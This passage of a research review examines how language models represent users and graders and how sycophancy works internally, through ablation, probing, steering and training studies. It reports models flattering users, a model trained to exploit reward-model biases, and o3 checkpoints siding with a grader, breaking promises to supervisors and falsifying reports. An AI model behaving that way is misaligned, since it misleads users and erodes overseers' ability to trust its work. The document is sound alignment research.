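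Such a pointer could be useful when a user supplies a fact the model doesn't know or corrects a real mistake. The experiments measured accuracy when the user gave no opinion, accuracy when the user gave a wrong one, and the sycophancy rate, so they don't show whether ablation also makes a model ignore correct information from the user. If it does, these heads would be part of a general mechanism for using what users say, and ablating them would fail the test of specificity.

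The study tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, with one stated opinion at a time. Within those limits, it gives stronger evidence than Pandey's study that the heads it identified cause sycophancy, because it compares prompts with and without a user's opinion, and ablating the heads reduces deference.

### Several kinds of agreement, mostly the same heads

In both of these studies, sycophancy means accepting a wrong answer. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three motives for agreeing in social situations. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to play a character who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to win approval, or one who gives way to avoid conflict. They compared these characters with a balanced, honest one across 948 situations, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has doubts about her treatment.

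The three characters often sounded alike. A language model that read only the replies and chose among five characters, including a deliberately blunt one, identified the right character 57.8% of the time. A linear probe on the activations identified the characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards. But each character had its own written instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions the model had received. In a further test without these instructions, where the situation supplied the motive, a probe was still 96.7% accurate. Jain and colleagues accept that this accuracy could reflect differences in the wording of the situations.

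The warm character, the flatterer and the conflict-avoider relied largely on the same attention heads, even though they were perfectly separable. The researchers ablated 96 heads in six layers, one at a time, and measured how much each ablation changed the model's predicted next words. For 26 heads, the effect was selectively larger when the model played the warm character. No head was selective for either of the other two. The abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry", but these results show mostly shared circuitry with some specialisation for the warm character.

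Even the specialised heads had little effect. Ablating the most important ones for the warm character together caused less than 5% of the disruption caused by removing the whole layer's output. The flatterer had no dedicated heads, yet it was the easiest character to induce. Adding eight directions to the neutral model's activations reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for the flatterer, 86% for the warm character and 40% for the conflict-avoider.

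Deleting the same kind of directions while the model played each character had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's output. Jain and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. But they deleted the directions only at the last token and in one layer at a time. The character's instructions were still in the prompt, and heads in later layers could attend to them again, so the weak effect is not surprising.

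The study used a single model, which replied as a fictional patient or employee rather than as an assistant answering its own user. The parts of the network used to portray a flatterer might overlap with those used to flatter a user, but the experiments don't test this. They are better evidence that behaviours can share most of their heads even when a probe separates them perfectly.

### What does training remove?

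Pandey argues that training against sycophancy "masks but does not remove" the circuit he found. His main evidence is Meta's update of Llama from version 3.1 to 3.3, which kept the same base model. If sycophancy is a removable layer, one might instead expect training against it to remove its mechanism.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared with judging statements | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
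| Rise in sycophancy when the direction is deleted | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Deleting the direction had a larger effect after the update. If the direction carries an error signal, the updated model seems to rely on that signal more when it contradicts users. The update also seems to have reduced agreement that doesn't depend on the signal, since with the direction deleted, the old model would agree with about 49.5% of wrong claims and the new one with about 30.5%. The update may have changed much else, because Meta did not design it as an experiment on sycophancy.

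A more controlled experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other without a separate reward model. Pandey built 1,000 such pairs from trivia questions. The preferred answer disagreed with the user in the half where the user was wrong and agreed in the half where the user was right. For comparison, he trained the same models on pairs with randomly shuffled preferences.

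Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to detect when users were wrong was used to check whether the internal structure had changed. On isolated false statements, its AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes were within the preset margin of 0.05, and shuffled preferences changed the scores by no more than 0.002.

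These results are good evidence that training can make a model much less sycophantic while leaving its ability to detect errors largely intact. This is one prediction of the removable-layer view. But the training mainly preserved a signal that the user is wrong, which a model needs in order to disagree. That signal's persistence doesn't show that the model still has a dormant mechanism for pleasing users.

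He also compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, a version that its developers trained further with DPO, but not against sycophancy. Zephyr's sycophancy rate was 3.6 times Mistral's, while the correlation between the two rankings of heads only moved from 0.846 to 0.848. This measure of structure barely changes whether sycophancy falls tenfold or more than triples, so it can't indicate how much of the mechanism for deference a model retains.

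Pandey suggests that some prompts could make models trained in this way go back to agreeing with users as they did before, which is plausible but untested. His training and test questions also used the same wording, "I believe the answer to … is …. Am I correct?", so the models may have learned little about resisting other kinds of pressure.

The opinion heads would be a better place to look for a surviving mechanism. Chen and colleagues compared them in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the user's opinion with a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)." The two models shared seven of their ten most important early heads. The ten strongest in the chat model averaged a recovery of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The later heads that retrieve answers hardly changed (0.118 and 0.117).

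Post-training therefore seems to amplify an existing mechanism for adopting stated answers. This fits the view that deference is an adjustable addition better than the view that training builds a new module. Measuring the same heads before and after training against sycophancy would show whether that training weakens them again or stops later components from responding to their output.

### Training against a direction

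In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sycophancy direction during training instead of deleting it afterwards. They started from a finding by Blank and colleagues that the open model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO. This happens even though a language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers in the training data sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones.

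The likely cause is how OLMo's developers produced the pairs. In most pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may therefore learn to resemble the large model in ways that are not visible in any single answer.

To prevent this, Fel and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction *w* for sycophancy and added a penalty to the training objective. Let *s* be the model's preference for the better answer over the worse one, and *h* the activation. The penalty is the average over training examples of

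*λ* × [(∇*s*·*w*)(*h*·*w*)]²

The term ∇*s*·*w* measures how quickly the preference changes when the activation moves along *w*, and *h*·*w* measures how far the activation lies along *w*. Their product is zero if the preference doesn't depend on *w* or the activation has no component along it. The model can therefore avoid the penalty by no longer using the direction or no longer representing anything along it. The experimenter sets the penalty's strength with *λ*.

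In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the penalty kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level and preserved nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks of general ability. Filtering the data or lowering the learning rate also reduced sycophancy but lost some of those gains. The penalty also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but some other penalties based on the same direction failed.

This is a promising way to stop a model from becoming more deferential, and it suggests that DPO increases sycophancy partly through this direction. But it only prevented an increase and left the existing sycophancy in place. The test also measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer after a user wrote something like "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." That measure includes corrections of real mistakes, so a model could improve its score by keeping wrong answers.

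The activations still contained information about sycophancy. The original direction detected sycophancy slightly less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still separated the examples perfectly. Some of the information had moved to a different direction.

Fel and colleagues trained an image network to classify birds while penalising its use of the background. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the network moved the background information to another direction, so they had to recompute the direction during training. When they used a method that erases the difference between group averages at a middle layer, the accuracy of linear probes at that layer fell close to chance. A non-linear probe could still identify the background almost perfectly, and linear probes could identify it again two layers later. If training has moved a signal in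 this way, deleting its original direction may have no effect even though the network still uses the signal.

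## How widely does a model use its picture of the user?

If sycophancy comes from a pervasive model of the judge, information about the judge should affect advice, tone, caveats and refusals as well as agreement with false claims. Several studies have looked at how language models represent their users and which answers change as a result. But the user is only one of the judges a model might represent.

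### The user, the rater and the reward model

Suppose a retired nurse asks a chatbot whether a supplement she takes lowers blood pressure. She is the user, and she understands medical terms and may hope the supplement works. The rater, who compared answers to similar questions during training, may have preferred a confident answer with references they had no time to check. The reward model learned to predict raters' choices, but it can have its own quirks, such as scoring long answers highly even when the raters would have found them tedious.

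Information about the user can help predict the other two, because raters often try to judge an answer on the user's behalf. But the nurse might want a blunt answer that a rater would have marked down as cold, so a model could represent her wishes accurately without representing the rater's preferences.

The sycophancy experiments vary only the user. They change what the user says or claims to be, while the raters and the reward model belong to the model's past and are the same for every prompt. This limits what a difference-in-means direction can reveal. Let *r* be a signal for what raters reward, present in every conversation, and let *s* be a signal that the user has stated an opinion. With everything else in *c*, the averages are

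*h*(opinion) = *c* + *r* + *s*

*h*(no opinion) = *c* + *r*

Subtracting one from the other leaves *s* and cancels the rater signal, even if every answer the model gives depends on that signal. So a sycophancy direction with no trace of the rater is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a rater.

### What can a probe read about the user?

Much of the recent work on user representations builds on a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues. As Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the study used linear probes to build a dashboard that showed users, in real time, a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could also steer the model by changing these estimates. Seeing the estimates helped participants expose biased behaviour and increased their sense of control.

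The dashboard study trained two kinds of probe on Llama-2-Chat-13B. Its "reading" probes used activations recorded after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and were 94% to 98% accurate. Its "control" probes used activations from the end of the user's message and were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but the study used these for steering.

These accuracies, though high, can't establish whether the model has a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on short strings of words and letters from the conversations, and the classifier predicted all four attributes almost as well as the probes did. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text revealed the attribute by design.

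Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a related problem with planted cues. They put explicit statements about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes to identify the stated attribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had an average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.99 out of 1. The score fell to 0.43 on natural conversations, which had no planted statement and where the correct label was the model's own answer when asked about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on them. So a probe that detects statements like "I am a teacher" almost perfectly may be a poor measure of what the model infers about users who don't describe themselves.

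The probe that best detects an attribute is not always the best at steering it, and no one type of probe is consistently better at either task. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with difference-in-means directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and difference-in-means directions were better at steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, which they suggest was partly due to the data. They also found that two measures of steering, a change in how the model perceives a situation and a change in what it does, can contradict each other. Making a model report that its user is wealthy therefore doesn't guarantee that it will treat the user as wealthy.

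### Which answers depend on the user?

To find out whether a user representation affects the model's behaviour, Holmov and colleagues learned one that they could write back into the network. They used two copies of the same model, with fixed weights. One copy read a conversation, and a learned matrix *A* compressed its activation at one layer into 128 numbers:

*v* = *Ah*

In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a 32-fold compression. The second copy saw only a multiple-choice question about the user, for example about their education. A second learned matrix *B* added the compressed information to its activation:

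*h*′ = *h* + *Bv*

Training adjusted *A* and *B* until the second copy gave the same answers as a model with the conversation in its context. The second copy was not given the conversation, so *v* was its only source of information about the user.

The researchers then changed *v* to alter what the model attributed to the user. They covered 13 attributes, including continent, gender, trust in AI and interest in the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change flipped the model's answer about the intended attribute 78% of the time. Steering the original activation by the same amount flipped it 21% of the time, and random vectors flipped it 13% of the time. The method's advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

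Answers about the other 12 attributes changed 37% of the time in Llama. These changes may partly reflect sensible inferences, since evidence about someone's income is also evidence about their education. But this method could not change one part of the model's picture of the user without often changing others.

The changes also affected ordinary answers. In Holmov and colleagues' examples, changing the user vector changed a story's protagonist and which film was recommended. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the models refused the same harmful request. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, had already found that whether a safety-trained model divulges harmful content depends significantly on whom it seems to be talking to.

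A picture of the user that influences stories, recommendations and refusals is fairly pervasive. However, these steering results show control, in Che and Li's sense, and not necessarily use. *B* was selected in training for its effect on answers about the user, so it may be an effective place to intervene rather than something the model normally uses to produce those answers.

### Does sycophancy depend on what the user seems to want?

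Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tested whether a model's picture of the user also affects sycophancy. They focused mainly on social sycophancy, such as telling users they did nothing wrong when they ask if they did. When the researchers asked models what such users probably wanted, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation".

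They then had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including that the user is right, wants emotional support, and wants information. They trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and steered along the probes' directions.

Strengthening assumptions such as the user's need for emotional support made the models' answers more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made the answers less validating and slightly more likely to challenge a doubtful premise. Contrary to one prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the models hedge more.

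Steering these assumptions reduced social sycophancy about as much as steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself, and it damaged the answers less. A reward model's score for overall quality fell by at most about 10% within the main range of steering strengths, compared with more than 50% in the worst case for direct steering. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions about the user are upstream of social sycophancy. If so, a sycophancy direction is a poor place to intervene, because it controls only one of the several effects of those assumptions.

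This interpretation is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a unique internal state, and that the directions might capture features of the language that merely accompany each assumption. Many of the probes were also trained on another model's scores. A direction in Llama that predicts how Google's Gemini would score a message must track something about the message, but it may not be tracking Llama's own assumption about the user.

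Cheng and colleagues attribute the models' assumptions about users to training on conversations between people, an explanation that also matters for the distinction between users and raters. They showed people the same messages and asked what kind of support the writer would expect. For messages that implicitly sought validation, 94% of responses named emotional support or reassurance when the writer was addressing another person, but only 58% did when the writer was addressing an AI. The models still assumed that users wanted validation.

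On this account, a model could learn to treat users as people who want reassurance without representing a rater. But the models studied had all been through post-training, so the raters' preferences could also have contributed.

The effects on factual sycophancy were much weaker and noisier. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because steering can't supply knowledge the model lacks and because their automatic scoring of factual answers was imperfect. Another possibility is that agreeing with a wrong answer to a trivia question depends less on what the user seems to want.

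### Agreeing on facts takes little knowledge of the user

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for that possibility. They gave seven open models, most with around 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. When a user said "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Having users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, such as a professor of computer science, changed the rate by at most 4.4% in any model.

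A rich user model would probably have produced a larger difference between a professor and a beginner, because a professor is more likely to be right about the subject and to notice if the model gets it wrong. Agreement in this setting seems to need only one fact about the user, the answer they gave. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found carry this kind of information.

The result mainly counts against the idea that the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives more weight to users who know more. It counts less against the idea that the model is trying to please the user. The professor and the beginner both said that the answer is B, so a model that predicted their approval would predict it for B in both cases.

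Grammatical person had a larger effect. When the prompt described the professor as someone else ("they believe") instead of as the user ("I believe"), every model became less sycophantic, by 13.6% on average. Because the professor's credentials were the same in both versions, this drop fits a tendency to please the user better than it fits deference to expertise. It could also reflect a much simpler habit of copying whatever follows "I believe".

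*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models also behave differently in a less artificial setting when they address the person with a stake in the answer. The same models judged posts about personal conflicts twice, once in an independent evaluation and once in a reply to the person who wrote the post. The replies moved towards agreement or avoided taking a position.

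Credibility may still matter when the contrast is stronger. Yao and colleagues found that base models leaned further towards a professor's claim than towards a claim from a stranger who was almost always wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a weaker contrast, since their beginners said they knew little but not that they were usually wrong. Deference to a source may also differ from agreement with a user, as *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) proposes in its subtitle.

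### Is expertise missing from the model or just unused?

Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the models ignore expertise because they don't encode it. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 32 for each kind of prompt and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The averages for the three levels of expertise were very similar to each other (0.90 to 0.997) and almost opposite to the average for prompts that gave an opinion without a self-description (−0.96 to −0.998).

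These numbers are weak evidence that expertise is missing. Cosines so close to −1 suggest that the activations were centred by subtracting their overall average. Suppose the four averages lie on a line, with the plain opinion at 0 and the three levels of expertise at 8, 9 and 11. The overall average is 7, and subtracting it gives −7, 1, 2 and 4. Every level of expertise now has a cosine of 1 with the other two and −1 with the plain opinion. The three levels are still at different points on the line, so a probe could distinguish them if the spread within each group was small.

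A single large difference, such as whether the prompt contains a self-description at all, can therefore hide smaller ones. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations, and the three levels overlapped, but such a plot shows only the directions along which activations vary most. Holmov and colleagues' probes identified explicitly stated attributes almost perfectly in the same model, although with different prompts. Llama more likely represents the user's stated background but makes little use of it when choosing between A, B, C and D.

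This would be an example of information that is present but not used for one behaviour. The model's picture of the user could also be detailed and widely used elsewhere while having little to do with factual sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues also describe sycophancy as emerging in two stages. The model first shifts towards the user's answer at around layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Then, in the last few layers, the predictions it would make with and without the user's opinion diverge sharply, which they interpret as a deeper change in its representations. They swapped late activations at layer 32. Inserting the activation from a run without an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%.

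But layer 32 is this model's last layer. The answer is largely settled by then, so swapping the activation may do little more than swap the answers. The experiment confirms that the late activations determine the output, but it can't show how the opinion influenced them. The second stage could just be the earlier shift in preference strengthening as the model approaches its output.

### A model trained to please its reward model

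The closest thing to pervasive rater modelling that researchers have examined in detail is a trait they deliberately trained into a model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models prefer, for example, recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases but not others.

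The model also began to act on the held-out biases, which it had never been directly trained to do. It often added a rhyming verse about the task after writing a poem, and it sometimes reminded people to call the emergency services after answering a question about law. It also became more likely to act on new biases that the researchers described in the prompt. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

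The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into features. One feature represented the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only on passages about the fictional study or the biases themselves.

They then presented 100 short questions and statements, each as the opening of a conversation between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the topic. When they presented the same texts without the conversational format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

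Suppressing these features made the behaviours much rarer:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the task to a poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Mentioning the emergency number after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The percentages in the last two rows are approximate because they come from samples of 50 answers. Still, the same small group of features contributed to verses, safety advice and civic encouragement, which have little in common except that the fictional reward model supposedly rewarded them.

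When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features that are normally active in recipes without chocolate, such as those for herbs, contributed more. Direct training had apparently built a habit of recommending chocolate in any recipe, and most of that habit bypassed the representation of the reward model. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The network had therefore learned both a general strategy of producing what the reward model scores highly and a crude habit that would have earned the same reward.

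This case shows that training can make a representation of the judge active in every conversation and let it affect unrelated answers. Comparing conversations with each other can miss such a representation. The bias feature was active in all of them, so subtracting one set from another would have largely cancelled it. The researchers saw how closely it was tied to the assistant's role by comparing conversations with plain text.

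This experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has the same result. The researchers gave the model documents describing the judge's preferences, then trained it to exploit those preferences. In ordinary post-training, the model is rewarded for answers without being told why they scored well, which makes it harder to learn an explicit picture of the judge and perhaps easier to learn separate habits.

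The planted representation was also simpler than what a human simulator would need. A taste for chocolate in recipes is fixed, so a model can satisfy it without considering what anyone believes. To tell a rater what they would find convincing, a model would have to work out, for each question, what the rater could see, what they already believed and which mistakes they would miss. The bias features provide no evidence of that ability, and the studies of users can't provide it either, because none of them varies who grades the answer.

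## What experiment would tell a localized model of the rater from a pervasive one?

To find out how widely a language model uses its representation of the rater, an experimenter has to change the rater while keeping the question the same. Nobody in the conversation should state an opinion on the answer, so that a change in the model's answer can't be simple agreement.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose we ask the model the retired nurse's question about her supplement several times, each time with a different rater. Let *y* be the model's tendency to endorse a claim in the prompt, and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be other properties of its answer, such as hedging, omissions and length. As before, *t* is 1 if the model represents the claim as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let *g*ₖ(*q*) be the value of property *k* that suits the question *q*, regardless of the rater.

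If there is a deference module, a signal *s* becomes active when someone states an opinion or objects, and it affects only agreement:

*y* = *t* + *s*, *x*ₖ = *g*ₖ(*q*)

If there is a shared rater model, a signal *m* represents what the judge believes, can check and will reward, and many mechanisms read it:

*y* = *t* + *am*, *x*ₖ = *g*ₖ(*q*) + *b*ₖ*m*

A real rater model would need more than one number, but a single *m* is enough to compare the hypotheses.

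If there are only separate habits, training has built many responses *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Each has its own trigger, and none involves a prediction about the judge:

*y* = *t* + *h*₀, *x*ₖ = *g*ₖ(*q*) + *h*ₖ

One habit might be backing down after an objection, and another might be adding a caveat to anything medical. A network can also combine separate habits with a shared representation. The model that Anthropic trained to exploit reward-model biases had a shared representation of the biases and a separate habit of recommending chocolate.

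We would expect a steerable direction under all three hypotheses, so finding one doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting the average activation on prompts without an opinion from the average on prompts with one gives the direction of *s*, *m* or *h*₀, depending on the hypothesis, and adding any of these makes the model agree more often. Side effects of steering don't distinguish the hypotheses either. If a stated opinion triggers separate habits of agreeing and praising, the subtraction gives the sum of their directions, and steering along that sum changes both behaviours even without a shared model of the rater.

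### Where the predictions differ

| Test | Deference module | Shared rater model | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rater's beliefs, with no stated opinion | No change beyond chance | Content, hedging, omissions and length change to suit the rater | Changes only where the description contains a familiar trigger |
| Teach the model a new, arbitrary fact about the rater | No change | Answers change wherever the fact is relevant | No change |
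| Ablate the sycophancy direction at all layers and repeat | Agreement no longer depends on the rater | All rater effects shrink if the direction carries *m*, but only agreement changes if the direction lies between *m* and agreement | Mainly agreement changes |
| Install the natural value from one rater's prompt into another's | Only agreement changes | Many kinds of answer move towards those for the first rater | Only the habit tied to that value changes |
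| Apply the same intervention to unrelated tasks | No effect without a claim to agree with | The effect carries over and fits what that rater would want in each task | Little carries over |
| Remove all information about the rater | Little is lost except deference | Answers fit their readers less well in many ways | Losses depend on which triggers disappear |
| After that removal, retrain on agreement alone | Agreement returns | Other rater effects may return with it | Only agreement returns |

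The best way to distinguish a shared rater model from habits is to give the model a new, arbitrary fact about its rater. Training can build habits only for situations it included. If a model learns for the first time that its rater distrusts percentages, and then avoids them in recipes, medical advice and football reports, it must be using the new fact.

Ablation is less decisive, because the direction might carry *m* itself or only the part of the signal that reaches agreement. In the second case, ablating it would lower agreement and change nothing else, even if the rater model is shared.

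Installing values uses the method that Che and Li applied to other behaviours. The experimenter would record the component along a candidate direction while the model answers a pharmacist, then write it into a run where the model answers someone with no medical training. Where the two original answers differ, the experimenter would report how often the second switches to the pharmacist's version. Values copied from a prompt about an unrelated person would provide a baseline.

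### Measuring more than agreement

An agree-or-disagree score misses much of what a model of the rater could change. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* examined replies that took no clear stance on unpopular opinions. These replies often discussed the least contested point in the post and did not address the user's actual claim. Others turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 sometimes asked open-ended questions instead. A scorer would count all of these as neutral, although each avoids telling users something they may not want to hear.

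Omissions are easiest to score against a list written in advance. For the nurse, the list might include the strength of the evidence, the usual dose and any interaction with blood-pressure drugs. A grader who doesn't know which rater the model was answering then checks which items appear.

Hedging should be measured on its own scale. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses five levels, from a direct argument without caveats to an answer so qualified that its position is hard to find. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) also separates hedging from giving in. It gives "you're completely right" almost no credit for hedging, because the model has dropped its claim instead of qualifying it.

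The agreement items could follow the simple design in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), where the model marks a user's exam answer as right or wrong while only the user's stated identity changes. Each question appears once with the correct answer and once with a fixed wrong one, so the experimenter can also see whether an intervention stops the model from confirming correct answers.

### An invented example

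Suppose an experimenter writes 400 agreement items, which quote the rater's view on the question, and 400 other items, which only describe the rater and ask for advice, a summary or a recommendation. The model answers every item for two raters, and a blind grader records whether the two answers differ in what they endorse, include or hedge.

Sampling alone makes some answers differ, so the experimenter also runs each item twice for the same rater. The two answers differ on 4% of items, both before and after the ablation.

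| Items on which the answers differ | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement items, two raters | 40% | 5% |
| Other items, two raters | 20% | 19% |
| Either kind, same rater twice | 4% | 4% |

Subtracting the 4% expected by chance gives a rough measure of the rater's influence. This measure falls from 36 points to 1 on agreement items, but only from 16 to 15 on the others.

Results from before the ablation already counted against the strict version of the deference module hypothesis, in which the rater affects only agreement. Differences on other items were five times as common as chance would produce, which the strict version can't explain unless those differences were legitimate adaptation. A weaker version is still possible, in which deference is its own module and something else adapts the other answers to the rater.

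The results are also evidence that the ablated direction did not carry a shared rater model. If it had, ablating it should have reduced the rater's influence by a similar proportion everywhere, leaving differences on about 4% of the other items, but differences remained on 19%.

The other items still have two possible explanations. The language model may have a shared model of the rater, with the ablated direction affecting only how that model produces agreement, or it may have many habits, one of which the ablation removed. Teaching the language model something new about one rater would help decide between these explanations.

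Someone who tested only the agreement items would have seen differences fall from 40% to 5% and concluded that the model no longer adjusted its answers to the rater. Pooling all 800 items would also mislead, because the overall rate would fall from 30% to 12%, which looks like a broad reduction even though almost all of it came from the agreement items.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

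Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They kept the tasks the same but changed what models believed about the automated grader that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If *R* is the rate at which a model uses double quotes, the measure is

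gap = *R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − *R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

A positive gap means the model's answers favour the grader. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that a change in a rate already near 0% or 100% could still show up. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

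The two authorities had to conflict because, in earlier trials, a model could follow one in order to please the other. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model given a rater's belief may use it as evidence about what the user wants or what is true.

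Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They covered three style choices and 14 coding evaluations. On average, the tendency to side with the grader rose over the run. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but small or uncertain on some others.

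They then taught the checkpoints that the grader and the leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
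| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

A deference module can't explain these results, because the style tasks gave the model no opinion to agree with. Separate habits also explain the style results poorly, since the preferences were arbitrary and reversed between the two copies. The experiment is therefore the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a general tendency to follow the judge. In the planted-bias experiment, by contrast, the researchers had trained the model to exploit the judge.

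This evidence has several limits. The judge was an automated code grader, and a preference for double quotes is much simpler than a person's beliefs about medicine. The documents about honesty described situations like the ones in the tests. Højmark and colleagues also restrict their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

The experiment measured behaviour, so its results don't show that one internal signal influences all of these choices. On tests aimed at this tendency, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. A model that works out the grader's wishes in writing may not need a standing representation of them in every conversation. Repeating the experiment while ablating a candidate grader direction would help to show whether the choices depend on a shared signal.

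### Changing who the user seems to be

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) varied the user, not the rater, and combined this with an ablation. In some conversations, users hinted at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Matched conversations had neutral remarks in place of the hints. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films.

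The hints detectably shifted the recommendations for four to seven of the nine identities, depending on the model, with 50 matched pairs per identity. Hints that the user was Black or a child did so in all five models. A strict deference module would not produce these shifts, because there was no opinion to defer to.

The researchers then averaged the activation differences for each attribute to get a direction *v* of length 1, and removed it at selected layers in three of the models:

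*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*·*v*)*v*

Setting *α* to 1 deletes the component, but the experiments used values as high as 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. At that strength, intervening on the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of films associated with the user's apparent race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also hinted at age. The same intervention on a random direction barely changed the share. Part of this effect may come from pushing the model away from the association, not just from removing information.

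The targeted content fell significantly in seven of 18 combinations of model and attribute, and in three of those seven the other attribute's content stayed the same. For example, removing gender from Mistral-7B reduced recommendations of films associated with the user's apparent gender by 16.9 points, while those associated with race changed by only 0.4. But in Qwen3-8B, removing race reduced age-related recommendations almost as much as race-related ones. Whether information about one user attribute can be removed without affecting another seems to depend on the model and the attribute.

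These results don't show that the models first infer an identity and then use it. A model might suggest films related to Kwanzaa simply because the conversation mentioned it, which would be closer to a habit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Another of their findings suggests that topic matters a lot. They tried to reconstruct the activation change from a conversation with two kinds of hint by combining the changes from two conversations with one kind each. The remaining error averaged about 35% of the change's length when all three conversations came from the same scenario, and about 90% when the single-hint conversations came from another scenario with the same identities. If each identity had a common signal, the reconstruction would have worked better across scenarios, though some of the good fit within a scenario probably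 came from repeated wording.

An experiment on raters could reduce this problem by keeping the rater's description separate from the topic. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) conveys the user's political orientation through ChatGPT's custom instructions or memory, so the question can stay the same. The rater's description could go there too.

### Does an intervention carry over to other tasks?

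Intervening on one kind of sycophantic agreement doesn't always affect another. The attention heads that Chen and colleagues linked to agreeing with stated opinions mostly differ from those behind giving in when a user only asks "Are you sure?" In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, steering carried over between facts and opinions much less in Llama than in Gemma. Separate habits would produce this pattern, but so would a shared model of the rater that produces agreement through several mechanisms.

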